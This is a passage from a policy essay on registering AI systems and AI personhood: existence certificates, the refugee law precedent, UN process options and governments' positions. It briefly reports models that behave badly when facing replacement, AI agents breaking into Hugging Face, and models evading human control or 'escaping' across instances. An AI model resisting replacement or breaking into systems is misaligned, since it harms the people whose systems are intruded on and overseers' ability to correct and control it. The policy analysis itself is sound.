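Even with good evidence, countries would still have to decide what legal conclusions to draw from it. Most American states treat a person as dead when the whole brain has irreversibly stopped working, and doctors determine whether that has happened. In 2013, California declared a 13-year-old girl, Jahi McMath, dead on this basis. Her family moved her to New Jersey, which allows religious objections to the brain standard, and the law there treated her as alive until 2018. The two states drew different legal conclusions from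 the same medical findings. Two countries could do the same with Ada, and better tests of consciousness would not resolve the disagreement unless the countries had also agreed on how much proof to require.

Applying the rules would bring more disagreement. Alexander and colleagues say that the rights of an AI person would have to follow from its nature and be assessed case by case. This reduces an advantage they claim for existence certificates, namely that a general rule would spare officials from writing a separate legal document for each system.

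### Thousands of certificates for one company

A developer with one eligible system could copy it and have thousands by the next morning. For example, Ada's maker might obtain existence certificates for 5,000 identical robots in a town with 20,000 human voters, and the country might then make the robots citizens. If all the robots and half the humans voted, the robots would cast a third of the votes. Their maker could change all their opinions with a software update.

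Certificates would bring influence even without citizenship. The robots could file 5,000 lawsuits, or 5,000 objections to a rival's planning application. Alexander and colleagues warn that one company might create hundreds of AI persons, each producing copyrighted work far faster than any human, although they note that much the same would happen if humans held the copyrights.

One remedy would be to give all copies of a system a single certificate. This suits copies that remain identical, but it would be unjust if each copy were a separate person. Engineers could measure how often the copies give the same answers, but that would not show whether they are separate persons, because two people who agree on everything are still entitled to a vote each.

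A developer's control over a system is a better test for political rights than the system's similarity to others. A state could refuse these rights to any system whose developer could still change it without its consent, however many copies there were, because no manufacturer can rewrite a human voter in this way. The rule would be easy to defend, but it would conflict with safety. Governments will want developers to be able to correct a dangerous model, and most people would be least willing to give the vote to a system that nobody could correct. As long as that is true, the safest course is to keep existence certificates separate from citizenship.

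A-corps have no votes. The danger they pose is financial, as with the cheap AI entities Zucca describes, and a register would have to make common ownership easy to see.

### How well the Refugee Convention works as a precedent

Alexander and colleagues answer these difficulties with an example from refugee law. Between 1949 and 1951, two high-level committees and several meetings of UN bodies worked to define a refugee. The drafters disagreed about whether a refugee had to fear persecution or only be outside her country and unable to return. They also had to say what made a fear "well-founded" and how an official could recognise it. They settled on a definition that states have used for 75 years, and UNHCR later wrote a handbook for officials on how to apply it.

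Alexander and colleagues point out that the definition leaves out many people, including those who flee a war without being individual targets, those driven out by climate change, and those persecuted for reasons other than their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. African states partly filled this gap in 1969 with their own convention, which covers people fleeing war. Alexander and colleagues conclude that an imperfect definition can be useful and that later law can improve it.

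Under the UNHCR handbook, officials recognise that someone is already a refugee rather than making her one. Alexander and colleagues describe non-fictional persons in the same way. The history supports them on one important point, since states can evidently apply a definition of that kind without agreeing on the philosophy behind it.

Refugee law also shows how slow and uneven the process of agreeing on and applying a common definition can be. The 1951 Refugee Convention covered only people displaced by events before that year, and states did not remove the limit until a 1967 protocol. UNHCR's handbook on applying the definition appeared in 1979. European governments that use the same definition have still accepted very different shares of applicants from the same country. AI systems may change beyond recognition within two years, so a handbook for them would be out of date if it took 28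 years to appear.

The comparison is weakest on what the drafters were deciding. They disagreed about which people to protect, but none of them doubted that refugees were people. A person whom the definition wrongly excludes keeps her human rights, at least on paper, while an AI system wrongly excluded would remain someone's property. Wrongful inclusion also has different consequences. Refugee status can end when the danger at home has passed, but a state that issued an existence certificate too readily could not simply withdraw it. The precedent is good evidence that governments can agree on a contested definition, but it doesn't help them decide whether there is anyone in an AI system to protect.

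### Dividing the work

Most of these questions have a part that scientists or engineers can answer and a part that only a legislature or court can.

| Question | Evidence from engineers and scientists | Decision for the law | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does one entry cover? | Which weights, memory and keys the system uses; how much an update changes its behaviour | The registered unit, and how much change it can survive | Retraining, a merger or a new model |
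| Who answers for an act? | Signed logs and the chain of permissions | Who pays if someone lends or steals a key | A stolen key or a false log |
| Are two copies one agent or two? | Shared memory and control; how far their behaviour has diverged | Who keeps the contracts, property and debts | The copies begin to act independently |
| Is the system a person? | Indicators of consciousness; evidence of moral reasoning | The criteria, and how strong the evidence must be | A new theory, a discredited test or a new architecture |
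| What rights would it have? | What pausing, copying or deletion does to it | Its basic rights, and their limits for public safety | Evidence that a pause does harm |
| How much influence may related systems have? | Who can modify them, and how often they act alike | Political rights and limits on common ownership | Mass copying or a change of owner |

Existing institutions are least ready for the last column. A court that decides who someone is expects the answer to hold, but a decision about an AI system's identity could stop being valid after any large update. A register would therefore need a duty to report changes and someone qualified to judge which ones mattered.

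Lawyers working without technical experts tend to write rules for AI systems without defining them. California's frontier AI law requires developers to assess the risk that a model will evade human control. Arbel and colleagues point out that the law has no rule for attributing an escape when one model has millions of instances, some of which start others. A developer could report in good faith that the model was still on its servers while an agent built on that model was running somewhere else.

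Engineers working without lawyers tend to choose whatever is easy to measure, and so make legal decisions without noticing. If they gave each session only its own identifier, an agent's debts would in effect disappear when the session closed. Anthropic also had to choose a unit when it promised to preserve its models' weights, and it chose the one it could store. It made the promise partly because some models behave badly when they face replacement. Arbel and colleagues observe that preserving the weights will not have the intended effect if the goals belong to an instance or a swarm rather than to the weights.

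Alexander and colleagues want governments to convene panels of jurists, philosophers, technologists, ethicists and policymakers to agree on criteria for personhood and on the basic rights and duties that come with it. This mix is sensible, and broader than that of the UN's scientific panel on AI, which assesses evidence and does not draft legal tests. But their list of tasks omits individuation, which should come first because a panel cannot test a candidate for personhood before deciding where that candidate begins and ends. The panels would also need civil registrars, who know how often official records are wrong, and people who have tried to recover money after an AI system harmed them.

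Choosing the technologists would be the most delicate part. Those who know the most advanced systems best usually work for the companies that own them, and those companies would lose the systems if a panel found them to be persons. Independent specialists don't have this conflict of interest, but they can examine a model's weights and training records only if the developer agrees or the law requires it. If a government set up a panel without the legal power to compel access, the panel would have to rely largely on what developers told it.

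## What a United Nations process could do, and the objections to it

The UN General Assembly can recommend that countries register AI systems, but it cannot compel them to. The Security Council can issue binding orders. In 2004 it required every country to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, about seven months after the United States proposed the idea. But any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto an order. A UN process could therefore do only what governments agreed to, which could range from setting up a committee to creating an agency with inspectors.

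### Seven forms the process could take

| Form | Effect on registration gaps | Effect on double registration | Whose consent it needs | A comparable effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working group | Finds them | Finds them | A majority in the General Assembly, or one UN agency | The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met ten months after the resolution that created it |
| Common definitions and data fields | Makes them easier to notice | Makes them easier to notice | Each registry that uses them | The UN's definition of legal identity took about two years |
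| Model law | Closes some where legislatures pass the same text | Prevents some, on the same condition | Each legislature | UNCITRAL's text on automated contracting took about two years to write |
| Mutual recognition | None | Often makes a second entry unnecessary | Each participating state | The Hague convention on authenticating documents was signed in 1961 and took effect in 1965 |
| Central index | Shows them to officials | Shows them to officials | A resolution to set it up, then each state that reports | The UN space register opened within months and got its treaty 13 years later |
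| Treaty with default rules | Closes them between members | Can name one lead state | Each member, by ratification | The 1961 statelessness convention took 11 years to write and 14 more to enter into force |
| International agency | Can press states to act | Can help settle disputes | Each member, by ratification, plus a budget | The International Atomic Energy Agency opened within four years |

The working group that Alexander asked for in 2023 would have no binding power, but in its first year it could usefully ask each government which AI systems must be registered, and whether that depends on where the servers are, where the developer is or where the system is sold. Anyone could then identify the pairs of countries whose rules would leave Tern, the stock-ordering agent, on no register or on two. Nobody knows how common such pairs are, and they may be rare.

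Common definitions would let officials compare entries. The European Union's database describes systems sold for particular uses, while New York's register describes companies, so neither office could easily tell from the other's records whether both were dealing with the same thing. A shared form could have separate fields for the model, the agent, the responsible company and any registrations elsewhere. It would have to suit countries without an AI statute. Oweke cites Singapore, which relies on voluntary frameworks and sector-specific rules, and India, whose 2025 guidelines are not binding.

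Numbering the entries would be easy, because the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, and the standards body ISO already run a scheme that gives each country its own branch of numbers to label whatever it likes. Two national AI registers using this scheme would never issue the same number, but they could still give Tern two different numbers unless the second office checked for an earlier registration.

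A model law is a text that legislatures can copy. If states A and B enacted the same test, only one would normally have to register Tern. But legislatures often change a model before passing it, and countries that want to attract registrations have the least reason to pass it. The UN's 1996 model law on electronic commerce has influenced legislation in more than 80 countries, partly because businesses wanted their online contracts to be valid. A registration law would mostly give businesses a new duty, so it might spread more slowly unless it also offered them something, such as the limited liability that Werbach suggests.

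Mutual recognition can help only AI systems that at least one state has registered, and it could take two forms. The first would follow the Hague convention, under which an official attaches a certificate to a document such as a diploma to show that its signature and seal are genuine. The certificate doesn't confirm that the contents are true, and the receiving country can decide for itself what the diploma is worth. Likewise, state C, which bans AI personhood, could accept that A really had issued Tern an existence certificate and still treat Tern as an object. In the second form, C would give A's entry the same legal effect as one of its own. That would save developers from registering twice, but it would also let them all use the register with the weakest checks.

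An official in B who found Tern on a local server could use a central index to check within minutes whether any other state had registered it. States would not need a treaty to start the index, just as the UN's space register began with a General Assembly resolution. The main weakness is that a missing entry would be ambiguous. Tern's developer might have broken the law, Tern might be below every threshold, or the country that registered it might not report to the index.

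Only a treaty could oblige an unwilling state to register a system. It could include the default rules discussed earlier, which assign such a system to its hosting state or to an agreed lead state. A treaty would also be slow. The UN's Economic and Social Council asked for a draft treaty on statelessness in 1950, and the resulting convention entered into force in 1975. An AI treaty begun now would take effect around 2051 at that pace.

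States could start sooner if they signed a short framework convention and added protocols later, as Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) recommends for AI governance in general. The convention might require only that each member keep a register and answer questions about it. A treaty could also be easier to join if it borrowed a rule from civil aviation. Article 38 of the Chicago Convention requires a country that departs from an international standard to notify ICAO of the difference. Under a similar rule, State A could keep its unusual test for registering AI systems if it told other states, whose officials would then know which of its systems might be missing from the register.

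### An international agency

In July 2025, China became the first major power to formally propose an international AI organisation. *Should AI Be Organized?*, by the Chinese legal scholar Jianyun Huang, develops this proposal into a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Governments would set it up by treaty to harmonise safety standards, monitor compliance and help poorer countries obtain technology and computing power. It would cover only civilian AI. Huang does not propose a register, but he wants the organisation to stop developers from moving to the jurisdiction with the weakest rules and to close gaps between uncoordinated laws, and registration faces similar problems.

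Such an agency could keep the central index and help when two states claimed the lead. It could also register agents that no state would accept, much as the UN's definition of legal identity lets an international authority issue papers to refugees. But it would have no territory, so it would need the host country's help to switch off a server.

The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took less than three years to conclude, from President Eisenhower's speech in December 1953 to the adoption of the text in October 1956, although Völkerrechtsblog warns that it took many. Giving the agency strong powers took decades. For most of its history, its inspectors worked mainly at sites that governments had declared, and it did not adopt a model agreement for wider access until 1997. An AI agency might likewise open quickly but stay weak for a long time. The IAEA also had the support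 of the United States and the Soviet Union, and an AI agency would need at least the tolerance of the United States and China.

The International Space Station is a more modest precedent for systems built from several countries' parts. Each partner keeps jurisdiction over the sections it supplied, and the partners waive most claims against one another. Under a similar rule, if an agent combined a French model with a Japanese one, France and Japan could each answer for its own component. But two models working together can cause damage that nobody can trace to either, whereas engineers can usually tell which part of a space station has failed. The waiver also protects only the partners, while an AI register would exist largely to help outsiders.

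### What UN bodies have done so far

Several UN bodies have mandates that relate to the subject, but by December 2026 none appears to have discussed registering AI systems, either as persons or as products.

The Legal Identity Agenda Task Force is the closest to what Alexander, Simon and Pinard have in mind. Three UN bodies, including the children's agency UNICEF, lead its work to help countries record births and deaths and give everyone a legal identity. Alexander and colleagues mention the task force in their account of legal identity but cite no work by it on AI. It already has much to do, since UNICEF estimated in 2024 that about 150 million children under five were unregistered.

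The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which writes model laws for commerce, has come closer to addressing AI agents. Under its 2024 model law on automated contracting, a contract can be valid even if no human reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's actions count as those of the person who uses it for that purpose. If a bakery uses Tern to order 400 sacks of flour, the bakery has ordered them. The model law treats such systems as tools and creates no register. It helps the flour merchant only if he can find out which bakery was using Tern.

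UNCITRAL also adopted a model law on digital identity in 2022, after about five years of work. It lets one country recognise an electronic identification made in another if the foreign method is at least as reliable. The law covers people and companies, and extending it to agents that act for a named company would be a fairly small change. UNCITRAL would be the natural body to draft a model law on registering AI systems as products, but it would be poorly suited to deciding whether any of them is a person.

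The International Law Commission has the most relevant experience, because it prepared the drafts for the 1961 statelessness convention. It does not appear to have taken up the status of AI. It usually works slowly and prefers subjects on which states already have some practice, and they have almost no practice of registering AI systems as persons.

ITU held an AI Governance Dialogue with 53 UN entities in Geneva on 10 July 2025 (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025, *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*). ITU's technical work may matter more for registration. Web browsers check secure sites using certificates in a format that ITU standardised in 1988, and a register of agents could use the same format for signed credentials. ITU's standards are voluntary until a national law or a contract requires them.

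The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts and first met in March 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the seven domains covered in the panel's July report, which range from economic effects to child safety and do not include registration. The panel's first thematic brief, on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, is more useful to the case for registering agents. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says that the governance challenge is moving from models to agents and that a local failure could spread across national borders. The practices it takes from other industries are incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards. None of these is a register, but an incident report is not much use unless it identifies the agent.

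The panel could help with technical questions, such as how much an update changes a system. Asking it which systems deserve rights would be riskier. Oweke argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose authority when they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy. That balance would be harder to keep on the question of rights than on most others.

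The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same General Assembly resolution created, brought nearly 170 states to Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Participants worried that AI rules were becoming more fragmented across regions, according to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. But CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports recurring themes such as access to technology, human rights and the protection of children. A government that wanted to discuss registration would have to raise it before the next meeting, in New York on 3–4 May 2027. The co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must seek "common understandings on priority areas" for a wider UN review in September 2027, according to Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

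UNESCO, a UN agency outside this group, told governments in its 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems should not receive legal personality and that responsibility must always lie with natural or legal persons. The recommendation is not binding, and Alexander and colleagues could reply that it suited the systems of its time, which they would also treat as objects. But any government that opposed existence certificates could cite it, and those running a UN process to issue them would have to explain why UNESCO's members had been wrong or why their position was now out of date.

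### Where governments stand

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested starting with safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and that the companies building them must be accountable (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Neither set of remarks, as reported, mentions registration. A year would be enough to set up a working group, a shared form or a voluntary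 index, but almost certainly not to agree on a treaty.

In September, the president of the European Commission and leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, signed the Finnish president's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The United States and China did not sign. The signatories asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems crossed certain levels of capability. To convene states at that point, the institution would have to know which systems existed.

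Both countries also stayed out of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, as did Google and Meta (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). The first list of signatories had six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). The list published a day later added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but no longer included the Japanese company Sakana AI (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

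The signatories promised to publish the non-sensitive results of their safety evaluations in a standard format and a shared public repository. The repository would have to record which model each result is about, so it would need many of the same definitions as a register. The signatories also agreed that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, said it was too weak.

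The US government has been openly sceptical. Donald Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes the agreement Trump reached with technology executives in September as relying mainly on self-regulation. But his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions, so the United States has not boycotted every attempt at cooperation. It might tolerate a voluntary index covering little more than American companies already publish. It would be very unlikely to accept a treaty or an agency with power over them.

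China is friendlier to international institutions, as its proposal for an AI organisation shows, and it already makes companies file details of many AI services. It would not necessarily support AI rights, however. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found that the statement by China and the Group of 77 developing countries at the Geneva meeting did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay all referred to human rights law. The article identified access to AI technology as the subject on which countries might make commitments. Common rules for listing products therefore have a much better chance of being agreed than common rules for recognising persons. They might attract poorer countries if they helped officials there find out who built the systems used in their hospitals and schools.

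### Sovereignty and the least willing state

Governments guard their power to decide who is a citizen and what counts as a company. A 1930 treaty on nationality laws leaves each state to determine under its own law who its nationals are. A UN rule that made Argentina recognise fewer companies, or Utah recognise an AI as a person, would meet strong resistance.

Most of the options need no such rule. An index records what each country has decided, and an authenticated entry does not oblige anyone to accept its effects. The 1930 treaty also requires other states to recognise a nationality law only so far as it is consistent with treaties, custom and accepted principles, so international law has never treated this power as unlimited. The objection is stronger against a default rule, which would oblige a state to register a system it had decided not to. Governments accepted a similar duty towards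 stateless people, but mainly because those people would otherwise suffer. Governments would have less sympathy for a stock-ordering agent, and the argument for the duty would have to rest on protecting the agent's users and the people it harms.

A process open to every government also risks settling for whatever the least willing one will accept. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) acknowledges that including all countries on formally equal terms gives the UN its legitimacy but also makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator. For registration, the result might be a form too short to identify anyone, or a threshold so high that it covers only a few models.

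Letting countries move at different speeds would reduce the problem. All of them could report a few basic facts, and those that wanted to do more could sign a protocol on recalls or lead states. A weak common minimum may also be less harmful for registration than for safety rules. If a UN safety standard let companies skip a test, some governments might drop tests they already required, whereas the EU could keep asking for training data even if a UN form omitted it. The danger is that a government would cite its few lines in the index as proof that it was supervising its developers.

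### Secrets

A register that held model files or details of security measures would interest rival companies, criminals and spies. Developers would hesitate to send this information to a UN office, and their governments would probably forbid it. The proposals of Hadfield, McKernon and their colleagues depend on keeping it within one national government.

An international index needs only a few basic facts, and everything else could stay in the national register. But the date of an entry might reveal that a company had finished a model. States could avoid this by publishing the entry only when the model went on sale, but the index would then leave out systems that companies use internally.

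Military systems would have to stay off the index, or no major power would report to it. Some governments would then be tempted to classify commercial models as military, particularly if an army was among the customers. The index could limit this by requiring an entry for any version of a model on public sale, even if the armed forces used another version. Gaps would remain, because outsiders could not check that the unlisted versions were really military.

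### Rules made too early

Common rules might settle too soon whether AI systems can be persons. A form with a compulsory box for the owner implies that every system is property. Adopting a treaty with overly generous criteria for personhood could be a worse mistake because, as Alexander and Simon argue, states have no legal discretion to withdraw recognition from natural persons. If countries set their own rules, they can learn from one another's mistakes instead of all making the same one at once.

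Alexander and colleagues expect resistance, noting that many religions and cultures object to giving non-humans a status like that of human beings, and that existing treaties refer to human rights. They reply that lawyers might read those treaties more broadly, and offer a thought experiment about humanoid extraterrestrials who land on Earth and want to join human societies. A court could plausibly decide that the drafters never meant to exclude them. But the example leaves out most of what makes AI systems difficult, because nobody would have built, copied or owned the extraterrestrials.

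Alexander and colleagues also say that the UN explicitly encourages a "progressive" approach to international law. The UN Charter does ask the General Assembly to encourage the law's "progressive development", but in the definition they quote, this means drafting rules in fields that international law does not yet regulate. That supports negotiating a new treaty about AI much more than it supports interpreting an old treaty about people to include machines.

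The simplest answer is to leave personhood out of the shared rules. A registration form could ask who is responsible for a system, and the answer could be a company, a court-appointed guardian or, in a country that allowed it, the system itself. Alexander, Simon and Pinard might find this disappointing, since they want a UN process largely because some systems may need a legal identity. But this approach would let countries work together now without agreeing about consciousness, and they would have a common record if one of them later issued an existence certificate.

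### Countries that stay outside

Some countries might refuse to join a treaty and instead make money from a register with lax rules, as a few have done with ships. The 1986 treaty on ship registration never came into force, so it could not stop them, and an AI treaty could fail in the same way.

Banking is a more encouraging example. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989, publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering, including non-members. Banks elsewhere tend to check business from listed countries more carefully, which makes it slower and more expensive. Mauritius went on one of the lists in February 2020, strengthened its controls and came off in October 2021. Countries with large markets could similarly publish lists of weak AI registers and require local businesses to make extra checks before dealing with an agent from a listed register.

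This would put pressure on a small country that needed foreign customers, but very little on the United States. A hospital in Belgium could manage without an agent registered on a remote island, but it would struggle to replace every American model, and Belgium's government would know that. If the United States stayed outside, other countries could still register the American systems sold on their territory, as the EU plans to do, but they could not make the United States act as the responsible state.

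### Alternatives to the UN

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities are concentrated mainly in the United States and China. An agreement between those two governments would cover most developers of frontier models and would be far simpler to negotiate than one that included 190 other governments. If each of the two registered every frontier model that its own companies trained, few frontier models would go unregistered, and only joint projects would be registered twice.

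It would work less well for agents. Anyone can download an open Chinese model, and a company in Brazil could turn one into an agent that neither the Chinese nor the US government knew about. The two countries are also moving apart, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). In November, the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report. A coalition with that purpose is unlikely to share a register with China.

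The Paris Call group might be a better start. Its member governments could open a common register to any willing developer, and because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have signed, some of the most capable American models could appear on it without US government support. Companies seem willing to discuss rules of some kind. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that on 23 September the heads of several large AI firms asked the UN to control the technology. But a company can leave a voluntary register whenever an entry becomes embarrassing, and injured customers would want to read the entry at just that time.

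Regional law has more force, because a company that wants to sell in the European Union has to obey it, but its reach is limited to that market. Völkerrechtsblog observes that the AI Act has not yet influenced other countries the way the EU's data protection law did.

Both the coalitions and the EU leave out most of the world's governments, including many whose citizens use AI systems built elsewhere. At the Barbados summit, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. If only the countries where developers are based write the rules, those rules might do more to help exporters register quickly and only once than to help a patient abroad find the manufacturer.

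An industry standard could be the quickest route. After the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, regulators struggled to work out which companies owed money to which. The G20 governments backed a common code for companies, the Legal Entity Identifier, and by 2014 a Swiss foundation was overseeing it. More than two million companies and other bodies now have one, and no country had to change its company law or ratify a treaty. Regulation helped the code spread. Since 2018, for example, EU rules have barred investment firms from making many trades for client companies without one.

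AI registers could use these codes almost immediately. If both A and B entered the code of Tern's developer, an official could search both registers for that company and see that each had listed Tern. The standard would help less with gaps. A company already has a home state, the one that created it, but its code wouldn't determine whether A or B had to register Tern. Governments would have to settle that between themselves.
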